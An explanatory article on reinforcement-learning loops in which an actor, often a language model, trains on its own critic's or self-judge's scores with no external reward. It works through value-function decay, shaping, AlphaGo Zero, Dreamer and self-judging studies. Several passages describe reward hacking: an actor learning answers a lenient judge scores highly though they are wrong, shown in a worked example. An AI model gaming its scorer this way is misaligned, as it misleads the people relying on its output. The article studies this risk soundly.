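# Training an actor on its own critic's scores when there is no external reward

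## What does it mean to train an actor on its own critic's scores?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and changes so that actions with higher numbers become more likely. Many of these systems have two parts. The actor produces behaviour, such as a move in a board game, a plan for a robot or an answer to a question, and the critic scores it. Training usually also depends on an external reward, which is a signal from outside both parts, such as the result of a game, a reference answer, a test run of a program or a human rating.

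Researchers have also built training loops without any external reward, mostly for language models. The actor writes answers, the critic scores them, and the score is the only thing the training optimizes. The critic is often the same model as the actor, given a different prompt. The designers still have a target, such as correct answers, but the critic can only estimate whether an answer meets it.

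### Policy, trajectory, reward and value

A policy is the actor's rule for assigning a probability to every possible action in each situation, or state. Training changes the numerical weights that produce those probabilities. A trajectory is the record of one run: a state, an action, a reward, the next state, and so on until the end. In chess, the states are positions and the actions are moves. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. Researchers often simplify this by treating the whole answer as one action. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for reasoning models, describes the common set-up for mathematics and code this way, with the model giving one answer to each question and receiving one reward at the end.

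Reward measures what happened at a single step. The value of a state is the total reward the actor can expect from that state onwards if it keeps its current policy, usually with later rewards discounted. A chess position may bring no reward and still have a high value, because wins tend to follow from it. Since value is a forecast of reward, there would be nothing to forecast without any reward.

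### The critic in ordinary actor-critic learning

In the textbook setting the critic is a value function, a learned estimate of the value of each state. The textbook chapter *Actor-Critic Methods* sets out the standard procedure, in which the actor's updates use the temporal-difference error:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ the state after it, r the reward for the step, V the critic's forecast, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expression compares the forecast before the step with the reward plus the discounted forecast after it. If the result is positive, the step went better than expected and the actor becomes more likely to take that action again. If it is negative, the action becomes less likely. Meanwhile, the critic shifts its forecasts towards the rewards the trajectory actually produced.

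Suppose an actor is learning noughts and crosses, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for everything else, and γ set to 1. The critic's forecast for the present position is 0.5, and the actor's move leads to a position with a forecast of 0.7. No reward arrives, so the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which mildly encourages the actor to repeat the move. If the game then ends, the final position has a value of 0 because no more rewards can follow. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.7 = 0.3 after a win and 0 + 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 after a loss. After a loss, the forecast of 0.7 was far too high, and the error lowers it.

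The reward in this example comes from the rules of the game, which determine who has won. The critic helps to interpret that reward by letting the actor learn from a move before the game is over and by spreading the credit for a late result over earlier moves.

This dependence is less obvious in some versions. *Lecture 36*, a set of university slides by Hasegawa-Johnson (2022), describes the actor as a network "trained to satisfy the critic". The actor's training loss contains only its action probabilities and the critic's estimates of how much reward each action will lead to, not the rewards themselves. But the critic learns its estimates from observed rewards, so those rewards still influence the actor through the critic. Training an actor on a critic's scores is thus ordinary, but doing so without rewards to correct the critic is unusual.

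An actor and a critic can share one network and still learn from an external reward. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, used a single neural network for its policy and its value function. It played both sides of the board, and *Actor-Critic Methods* notes that because each game had a winner and a loser, training could reinforce winning play.

Deleting r from the formula leaves γV(s′) − V(s), which only compares one forecast with another. If γ is below 1, the learning rule eventually drives the forecasts to zero in every state, which makes this difference zero as well. A critic that replaces the reward therefore needs a standard from some other source, which for a language model is mostly its earlier training.

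### The loop without an external reward

Once such a critic exists, the procedure is short.

1. Generate: the actor receives a question and produces one or more answers.
2. Score: the critic reads each answer and assigns it a number or a verdict.
3. Update: the training algorithm changes the actor's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. Repeat: the changed actor answers new questions, and the critic scores those answers in turn.
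5. Stop: the designers end the run after a fixed number of updates, or when the score no longer rises.

Choosing when to stop training can reintroduce outside information. If the designers keep the version of the actor that does best on questions with known answers, those answers have influenced the result, even though no update used them.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, use almost the simplest form of the loop. In their first experiment, the actor solves school mathematics problems. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, and the critic then receives the problem, the full solution and the extracted answer, followed by "Is the answer correct?" The score is the logarithm of the probability that the critic assigns to "Yes" as the next word. They call this a meta-question because the same wording fits every problem in the dataset,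 while a question like "Is the answer 5?" would fit only one. Their method also allows several meta-questions and several critics, with fixed weightings that an expert chooses in advance. In the mathematics experiment the critic is live, meaning that it is the actor itself with its current weights. They also test a frozen critic, which keeps its initial weights throughout.

This work builds on Reinforcement Learning Contemplation, a 2024 method in which a frozen copy of the model graded the model's own output on a rating scale. Later variants differ mainly in the form of the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a self-judging set-up as a baseline for another method. In this set-up, a frozen copy of the starting language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judges each candidate answer separately. The answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge outputs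 "Yes" and 0 otherwise, and this reward uses no ground-truth annotations. The set-up also keeps a small reward for correct formatting, which is an outside rule but gives no information about whether the answer is right.

Other systems look similar but are not closed in this sense. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains models that reason about sound, using a periodically refreshed copy of the actor's weights as the critic. The critic compares two reasoning paths from the same actor and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Training adds this score to a separate reward for the outcome. Because the actor learns from both, results from such a system are weak evidence of what the critic's score could do alone.

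Even in the pure case, people write the questions, the judging prompt and the first training data. Yang and colleagues place critics that a model trains for itself on the boundary between evaluators that apply human criteria and rewards that need no human evaluation, because many of these critics still rely on human-written prompts, human-specified judging formats or an initial round of supervised training. "No external reward" refers only to how each new trajectory is scored, and the critic's standard may still come from people.

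### Three things called a critic

The literature uses the word critic, or treats something as a critic, in three quite different cases, and titles can mislead.

A value function forecasts the reward that will follow from a state. It has to learn that forecast from rewards, so by itself it cannot replace them. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses "critic" in the textbook sense of a value function, although its title suggests a model that judges itself. The method estimates values from the actor's internal states and uses them as a baseline for the rewards. The rewards come from programs that check the correctness of answers to 92,000 questions in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading.

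A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it before they train the actor, typically on human comparisons between pairs of answers. It can then score any number of new answers, so no person needs to rate anything during the actor's training. Some reward models score a finished answer, while others, known as process reward models, score each step of the reasoning.

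A language model acting as a judge is given a prompt that describes what to look for. It replies with a verdict, a score or a choice between two answers, sometimes after a written analysis. This needs no special training, though developers may add some. When the judge is the same model as the actor, it is called a self-judge. The critics in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments are of this type, with the probability of "Yes" used instead of a written verdict.

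The term "critic-free" can also be misleading, because it doesn't specify where an algorithm's rewards come from. Yang and colleagues use it for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, and it is correct in the textbook sense because GRPO has no value network. But GRPO still needs rewards, and if they come from a language-model judge, it is training an actor on a critic's scores.

### Two meanings of self-play

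The term "self-play" is similarly ambiguous. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it in the classical sense, in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play has helped programs reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and poker. The agent supplies its own opponent and generates all its own experience, but the result of each game follows from fixed rules that neither player can change.

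Writers on language models also use the term when a model produces answers and then judges them. There is usually no opponent, and no rules settle the outcome. In a related variant, one copy of the model invents tasks and another solves them, but an external checker may still judge the answers.

Yang and colleagues ask separately where the experience comes from and where the reward comes from. A Go program in self-play generates its own experience, but its reward comes from the rules. A self-judging language model may work through questions that people wrote and supply its own reward. The success of self-play in Go is therefore good evidence that a system can learn from games it generates itself, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from its own verdicts, because in Go a mistaken forecast is eventually tested against a real result.

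### Why designers want the loop

External rewards work well where they exist. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run generated code against tests, and training on such checks has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning models. But every new task needs an answer, a test or a comparable standard, and these are expensive to produce in expert fields. Rentschler and Roberts add that human feedback does not scale and that automatic checkers tend to cover only a narrow domain.

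For some tasks, a larger budget would not solve the problem. Several pieces of creative writing may all be good responses to the same request. The record of an agent's work on a long task may take a person hours to read, and whether the agent did well may depend on later consequences. Yang and colleagues point out that as tasks approach or exceed the level of experts, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. In that case, the evaluation already relies on a learned critic.

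A critic that could score any answer would remove this limit, though each score would take some computation. It would also give a finer signal than a check that returns only right or wrong, because an answer to which the critic assigns a 60 per cent chance of being correct would get a higher reward than one with 30 per cent. The case for the loop assumes that such differences track the target closely enough to be worth learning from. The designers usually cannot check this assumption on the tasks for which they want the loop, because those tasks have no labels. Rentschler and Roberts name the main risk at the outset: the actor may learn to produce answers that the critic scores highly but that do not solve the problem.

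### How a score changes the actor

Training uses the critic's scores to update the actor's weights. Most language-model experiments do this with a policy gradient or preference pairs, and many add a penalty to limit how much the actor changes.

A policy gradient adjusts the weights in the direction that makes a given answer more likely, in proportion to that answer's advantage. The advantage is the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds a baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), commonly uses a value network as the source of the baseline, and for language models this network is often about as large as the actor. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the extra network. It samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each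 answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO also caps how much a large change in an answer's probability can improve the objective, which discourages overly large updates. Rentschler and Roberts subtract the mean score but don't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing weights questions differently according to their difficulty. When all the answers to a question score almost alike, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages.

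Subtracting the mean leaves only the score differences within a group to train the actor. A critic that gives every answer the same high score therefore provides no training signal. A lenient critic does no harm as long as it ranks the answers to each question well and spaces their scores sensibly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a reference model's probabilities as the baseline. The update does not depend on how far apart the two answers' original scores were. The pairs may come from people, a reward model or the actor's own verdicts. Yang and colleagues cite Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method in which one model writes several answers, judges them all, and trains on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring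 answers. A fixed set of pairs can go out of date as the actor changes and begins to write answers unlike any in the set. New rounds of generation and judging address this and make DPO another form of the loop.

The KL penalty is a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the actor from before training. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training then maximises

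expected score − β × KL(actor, reference)

where β sets the price of moving. With a large β the actor stays close to its starting point, and with a small one it can follow the score almost freely. If training reaches the exact optimum, each answer's final probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(score/β). The penalty contains no information about correctness. It protects whatever the reference model did well and also whatever it did badly.

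### One update, worked through

In this example with invented numbers, an actor gives four different answers to one question, and only answer B is right. The critic reads each answer and assigns a probability to "Yes, correct". As in the method of Rentschler and Roberts, the score is the natural logarithm of that probability, and the advantage is the score minus the group mean, which here is −0.51.

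| Answer | In fact | Probability of "Yes, correct" | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.41 |
| B | right | 0.8 | −0.22 | +0.29 |
| C | wrong | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0 |
| D | wrong | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.69 |

The update pushes the wrong answer A up the most, pushes the right answer B up somewhat less, gives no push to C and makes D less likely. This happens even though the critic scored the answers fairly well, with B near the top and the worst answer, D, at the bottom. A checker with the reference answer would have given B a reward of 1 and the others 0. The advantages would then have been +0.75 for B and −0.25 for each of the others, so the update would have made A less likely.

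The first step of training on the critic's scores can make the actor more accurate. Suppose the actor can give only these four answers and starts by giving each a probability of 25 per cent. One policy-gradient step of size 1, applied to the numbers from which the actor computes its probabilities, moves A to about 27.5 per cent, B to 26.7, C to 24.9 and D to 20.9. Accuracy rises slightly because most of the probability that A and B gain comes from D.

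The improvement does not last if the scores stay fixed. As A and B gain probability, the average score rises. B, the right answer, scores −0.22, so once the average passes that value, B has a negative advantage and the update starts to lower its probability. With enough steps and no penalty, nearly all the probability ends up on A, which makes the average score as high as it can go and leaves accuracy close to zero.

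A KL penalty changes where this process ends. With the four equal starting probabilities as the reference and β at 1, the optimum gives A about 35 per cent and B, the correct answer, about 31, up from 25 at the start. With β at 0.1, A gets roughly 75 per cent and B roughly 23, so the actor ends up less accurate than it began. A stays ahead of B in both cases because the penalty weakens the effect of the critic's ranking without changing the order.

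Other ways of using the judge would fail differently. If the judge output only its more likely verdict, it would output "Yes" for A, B and C, and each would receive an advantage of +0.25, including C, which the log-probability score had left alone. DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates would train the actor to prefer A to D, though both are wrong, and would not use B, the only right answer in the group.

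## Where does the critic's knowledge come from when no reward arrives?

Before the first update, the judge in the worked example gave the right answer B a probability of 0.8 and the wrong answer D a probability of 0.3, so it must have already learned to tell them apart. For a language model, that learning is long and varied. A value function is a simpler place to start, because a little algebra shows why its forecasts decay to zero without rewards when γ is below 1.

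### A value function that never receives a reward

With the reward term missing, the critic's update is

V(s) ← γV(s′)

With no reward, the new forecast for a state is the discounted forecast for the state after it. The table shows an example in which three states form a cycle, from A to B to C and back to A. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the critic starts with arbitrary forecasts. Each sweep updates all three states at once, using the forecasts from the row above.

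| Sweep | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.720 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.162 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.365 | 0.583 |

After three sweeps, each forecast has passed once around the circle and shrunk to 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, of its original size. After 30 sweeps, about 4 per cent remains. The forecasts stop changing only if V(A) = γV(B) = γ²V(C) = γ³V(A). Since γ is below 1, all three values must then be zero.

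The same argument works for any number of states. Each update replaces a forecast with γ times another forecast, or with γ times an average of several if the next state is random. Every sweep therefore shrinks the largest forecast to at most γ times its previous size, so zero is the only bounded solution. Along an endless chain of new states, forecasts that grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step also satisfy the equation, but they are unbounded, and the rewards they predict never arrive.

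Zero is also the correct forecast when no reward arrives. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the highest possible return as Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest single-step reward. If every reward is zero, every return is zero. The learning rule is therefore working properly when it drives the critic's initial estimates to zero, because no reward ever supported them.

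Setting γ to 1 stops the shrinking, but the critic still ends up rating all the states alike, so its scores can't guide the actor's choice of action. If the critic moves each forecast part of the way towards the next state's forecast, all three states in the circle settle at 0.5, the average of their starting values. Starting values with a different average would settle at a different constant.

Arbitrary initial forecasts can also delay learning. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) noticed this in DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly from imagined experience. Its randomly initialised critic and reward predictor could forecast large rewards at the start of training. The researchers set the output weights of both to zero, so that both began by predicting zero.

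### Rewarding the actor for changes in a fixed critic's forecast

Designers can prevent the decay by freezing the critic. Suppose V keeps its values and the actor receives γV(s′) − V(s) as its reward at each step, so that it earns credit when the forecast rises. Over three steps, the total discounted reward is

[γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[γV(s₃) − V(s₂)]

The term γV(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²V(s₂). They cancel, leaving γ³V(s₃) − V(s₀). The sum telescopes in the same way for a trajectory of T steps:

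total reward = γᵀV(s_T) − V(s₀)

The actor cannot change its starting state, so only the first term can train it. It learns to end in a state that the critic rates highly. If that rating is positive and γ is below 1, the actor also learns to reach that state quickly.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic rates the starting state 0.5. One route passes through a state rated 0.9 and ends in a state rated 0.6. Another passes through a state rated 0.1 and ends in one rated 0.7. The first route's total is 0.81 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.014, and the second's is 0.81 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.067. Training favours the second route, although the critic rated its middle state very low.

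This kind of reward is called potential-based shaping. Researchers normally use it to speed up learning when a real reward exists but arrives late. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the real reward at each step. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also showed that no other form of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

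The guarantee makes shaping safe, since even a badly chosen potential cannot change which policy is best. But it also means that the potential cannot provide a goal when the reward doesn't. If the real reward is always zero, every policy is equally good with or without shaping.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that use Q-learning, a method that stores a forecast for each action in each state. One receives the shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with the potential already added to its forecasts. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates. A critic used for shaping therefore works like prior knowledge, which real rewards can confirm or correct. Without real rewards, the potential added to the second learner's forecasts decays towards zero, as in the three-state circle.

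Tasks that end need more care, because the actor's choices affect the final term γᵀΦ(s_T). Grześ gives an example with two possible final states, one with a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the actor wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops.

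Without external reward, this remedy would remove the whole training signal, because every trajectory from the same start would earn −V(s₀) whatever the actor did. Designers therefore have to keep the final term, so the actor learns only from the critic's estimate of the last state's value. When a language-model judge scores a finished answer, its score serves as this final term. Scoring each reasoning step by the change in the critic's estimate can spread the credit over the steps, but with γ = 1 the total for each answer still depends only on the first and last estimates.

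A designer could instead reward the actor with the forecast V(s′) itself at every step. The sum of these rewards does not telescope, but the actor may learn to keep returning to high-scoring states. Grześ recalls a similar problem in early shaping experiments, where a positive reward in one area made it worthwhile to visit that area repeatedly. Wiewiora notes that potential-based rewards give no net gain over any cycle of states.

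### Game results in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero is one of several successful systems that only appear to escape these limits. Its value function learned from the results of finished games. DeepMind (2017) wrote that the program learns "from the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself", and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, likewise describes it as "its own teacher". Both descriptions are fair about the moves, because no human games were used in training.

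Before each move, the program searched through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its network's move probabilities and value forecasts. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so its preferences served as a training target for the network's moves. Once the game had a winner, training minimised

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value forecast v with the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term moves the network's move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, and the last penalises large weights θ. If v was 0.6 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. If the player won, it is 0.16. The target z is the actual result of the finished game, unlike the target in the update V(s) ← γV(s′), which is another forecast.

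The program could start from random play because even a badly played game has a winner. It played 4.9 million games in three days. For comparison, the team trained a second network of the same design on moves by human experts. That network was better at predicting expert moves and the results of professional games, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. In Go, game results determined by the rules were enough to surpass a critic trained on human records.

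AlphaGo Zero used its own evaluation to decide some self-play games. To save computation, the program resigned when the search value fell below a threshold, so these games were not played out to confirm the loss. Silver and colleagues disabled resignation in 10 per cent of the self-play games and played these to the end. They set the threshold to keep the share of resigned games that the program could have won below 5 per cent. The critic's evaluation could replace the result in most clearly lost games because the researchers kept checking it against real results in a sample.

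Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They added a score of 0 for draws and trained the value function to predict the expected outcome. They also removed AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new version beat the current best player by a set margin before generating training games. The rules of each game still determined the score of every final position.

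*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) removes only the numerical scale of the reward and keeps the game outcomes. Its version of AlphaZero needs just a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. A player's reward is the share of recent games that ended worse for that side. For example, a win in 11 moves that ranks above 80 per cent of those games earns 0.8. The same win earns less once the players improve and quick wins become common.

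One test of the method used a small board game in which each player moves a chess king and tries to reach the opposite side or capture the other king. The ranking covered the last 125 games, recording who won and how long each game took, and placed quick wins above slow ones. Before the first games finished, every outcome had the same reward and play was completely random, and learning began only when there were real outcomes to rank.

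### Recorded rewards in Dreamer

Dreamer is a series of agents that train in imagination. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version. Each agent has a reward predictor and a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards. The world model and reward predictor learn from this record. The actor and value function then train on imagined trajectories that branch off from stored ones, with predicted rewards in place of real rewards.

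In the imagination stage, the actor learns only from the scores of learned models. But the agent then returns to the environment, where new rewards can expose errors in the predictor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same division, in which the world model learns from real data and the actor and critic learn from imagined trajectories. DreamerV3 also trains its critic directly on real rewards, giving imagined trajectories a weight of 1 and stored real ones a weight of 0.3. Including the real trajectories improves the critic's forecasts when rewards are hard to predict.

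Dreamer 4 comes much closer to a loop without external reward. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train it entirely from recorded data (offline reinforcement learning). They first train a world model to predict Minecraft video, then fit the actor and a reward predictor to the actions and rewards in the dataset. In the last phase, the actor practises only inside the world model. The reward predictor stays fixed and scores the imagined trajectories, a value function learns from those scores, and a KL penalty keeps the actor near its starting policy.

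The resulting agent could obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the game during training. The last phase of training used no external reward, yet the actor improved on the behaviour in the recordings. This is good evidence that a frozen critic can still be useful after rewards stop. However, the critic had already learned which events in the game counted as success. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces this knowledge to metadata in a dataset of people playing Minecraft.

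### Tasks that an agent sets itself

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that trains an agent "without any external reward". Two policies, named Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. Alice performs some actions and stops. In one version Bob must then undo what Alice did, and in the other the environment resets and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped.

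Leaving out a scaling factor, Bob's reward is minus the number of steps it takes, and Alice's is the number of extra steps Bob needed, or zero if Bob was at least as fast. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, Bob earns −12 and Alice earns 7. If Bob fails, its step count is set to all the steps left in the episode. These rewards lead Alice to look for short tasks that Bob cannot yet do well, so the difficulty rises as Bob improves.

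Sukhbaatar and colleagues call the rewards internal because they do not depend on any task set by a designer. By the definition used here, they still contain an external signal, because the environment determines whether Bob has reached the required state and how many steps it took, and neither policy can change this by scoring itself favourably. In a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Bob learned from Alice's tasks how to move around and operate the objects. It learned to go to a particular flag only from the external reward for reaching it, but after practising with Alice it needed far fewer of these rewarded episodes.

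A closed loop for a language model usually has no equivalent of this check. The judge can score an essay, but nothing in the environment records whether the essay is good.

### What a language-model judge brings with it

*Reinforcement Learning* compares Dreamer 4 to language models, which developers pretrain on large, diverse datasets and then train on text the models generate. Dreamer 4's critic learned about the target from recorded rewards for the same game. A language-model judge has usually had no rewards for the exact task, so it has to rely on more general training.

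Most of that training is pretraining on text. The model predicts the next word of a document and is adjusted to make the actual next word more likely. The documents include worked solutions, proofs, reviews and discussions where people point out each other's mistakes. From these the model can learn what correct work looks like and what people tend to write about incorrect work. But pretraining teaches the model to predict text whether or not it is true, so the model learns to predict common misconceptions as well as facts. When a judge assigns a probability to "Yes" after the question "Is the answer correct?", that probability is initially a prediction of how the text would continue.

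Developers then often train the model on human feedback, which can teach it to judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. The feedback also passes on the raters' limits, because they may have given good ratings to answers with errors they didn't notice.

Many reasoning models have also been trained with rewards from automatic checkers. If a self-judging experiment starts from such a model, part of the judge's skill may come from thousands of earlier external rewards, even if the experiment itself uses no labels. An improvement in mathematics would then be weak evidence that the same loop could work in a field that has never had a checker.

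Without an external reward, the critic relies on what it learned in its own training, and the loop adds nothing to that knowledge. Suppose a government changes a tax rate after the critic's training data ends. The actor sometimes answers with the old rate and sometimes with the new one, and the critic scores the old rate higher. Each round of training then makes the outdated answer more likely, and generating more answers doesn't help because they give the critic no evidence that the rate changed.

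A judge with a fixed stock of knowledge can still reach new conclusions. For instance, it can check the arithmetic in a solution it has never seen. A model may also recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one, which is why self-judgment can bring gains at all. A live critic gains no outside facts, because every change to its weights comes from scores the model gave itself. In the tax example, those changes might make the judge stricter or more lenient, but they would not give it the new rate.

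## How can a model gain from its own judgments?

The model in the tax example could not learn the new rate by judging its own answers. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a general rule in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The rule makes it puzzling that a model can ever become more accurate by training on its own answers and scores.

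Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model may contain "hidden knowledge", meaning good answers that it could recognise but seldom produces. Training cannot create this knowledge, but it can make it easier to reach, much as practice lets a student write down at once a proof that used to take an hour of trial and error. This works only if the critic prefers the better answers among those the actor already writes, and training makes those answers more frequent.

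### Checking can be easier than producing

Solving a sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and block. If a language model is also better at checking answers than at producing them, its judgments contain information that its first attempts did not use.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this measurable as the generation–verification gap:

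gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps after judging them − accuracy of all its answers

In the earlier example, the actor gave four equally likely answers and only B was right, so its accuracy was 25 per cent. If a filter keeps every answer that the critic gives a probability of at least 0.7, A and B remain, so accuracy rises to 50 per cent and the gap is 25 points. If the filter keeps only the critic's top answer, A remains, which is wrong, so accuracy falls to zero and the gap is minus 25 points. The gap therefore depends on the filter as well as the actor and the critic. In the general definition, the score can give each answer any weight, and keeping or discarding answers is the simplest case.

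Song and colleagues measure the gap before any training, which separates the model's judgment from other effects of fine-tuning. After one round of training, two of their models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they had also learned the answer format that the benchmark required. If the researchers had only compared accuracy before and after training, they would have attributed this extra gain to self-judgment.

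The experiments used base models, which had only been through pretraining, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. In mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly all the judging methods. Medium-sized and large models always gained when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but some of them gained nothing when the score was just the probability of the word "Correct". A stronger judge increased the gain, while a stronger actor reduced it because its remaining errors were harder to spot. The judges also scored generously, and 10 out of 10 was the most common score for every model. Combining different kinds of check helped somewhat. The largest Qwen-2 model gained 3.65 points when an answer had to pass three checks, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 points for each check alone.

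On trivia questions, the gap almost disappeared. Accuracy for Qwen-2 models ranged from 14 per cent with 1.5 billion parameters to 41 per cent with 72 billion, but filtering never added a full point. A model needs the same fact to recognise the right answer to a factual question as it does to give that answer, as in the tax example.

On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter version started at 2.1 per cent and gained nothing, even though checking a sudoku solution is simple in principle. Song and colleagues suspect that during pretraining most models had seen people check mathematics but not sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

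Repeating the process soon stopped producing gains. On school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of judging and training, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but it lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts at a question was right. It had probably removed some rare correct answers that the judge did not recognise.

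### Judging after the consequences are visible

A judge can also have more information than the actor had. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested six models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent types commands to complete tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. Three were decision models, which choose among given options or return a score instead of writing text. The other three were general language models queried in the same way. Each model served as both actor and judge.

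As actors, all six models struggled when one step had to come before another. JEV, one of the decision models, completed 70.8 per cent of tasks with two independent parts but only 14.7 per cent of tasks whose parts had a fixed order. When the goal was to heat a mug and put it on the table, JEV often put the mug down unheated if it was already beside the table. In 116 situations of this kind, it gave the required step only 14.6 per cent of its probability. This rose to 77.6 per cent when the researchers shortened the goal to "heat a mug". JEV could therefore identify the right step, but it tended to favour the easier part when given the full goal.

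The same models then judged actions in recorded runs. In one run, the agent put a mug in a cabinet too early, took it back out, heated it in a microwave and returned it to the cabinet. Given the run only up to the action being scored, JEV gave the early placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. Given the whole run, it gave them 0.60 and 0.76. The scores also depended on the question. When JEV was asked whether each action had helped, it scored actions that completed part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When it was asked whether the task would succeed, the gap was only 0.05, because every action in a run leads to the same outcome.

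A model that is a poor actor can still be a useful critic. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the usual reward for completing the task plus JEV's score for each action. It completed 82.9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 72.8 per cent for training on the outcome reward alone, a figure they took from an earlier study. JEV itself had completed 42.9 per cent as an actor.

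The result is less informative about a closed loop, because the outcome reward stayed in place and the critic was a different model from the actor. Hindsight also gives the judge outside information, because the record of a run includes the environment's responses, such as a message that the mug is now hot.

### Sharpening: making favoured answers more frequent

A model may recognise a good answer without being likely to produce it. Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for any process that makes a model more likely to give the answers it scores highly. The score may come from a judging prompt, but their mathematics uses a simpler score, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model assigns to the whole answer, so the critic is just the model's confidence.

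A model can gain from being rewarded for its likely answers, even though it already gives them most often, because it writes one word at a time and the most likely first word may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of starting with "A" and a 0.4 probability of starting with "B". Two equally likely endings can follow "A", so each of those answers has a probability of 0.3. Only one ending can follow "B", so that answer has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, starts with "A" and misses the most likely answer. For long texts, finding the most likely answer can be intractable, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

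Training with a KL penalty can close this gap. When the score is log p, the factor exp(score/β) by which the optimum multiplies each reference probability becomes p^(1/β), so

new probability ∝ p × p^(1/β) = p^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 0.5, training cubes every probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The three answers in the example go from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to about 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54. The answer that starts with "B" now has more than half of the total, and Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds such an answer. The model now directly produces an answer that it previously had to search for, although it has learned no new facts.

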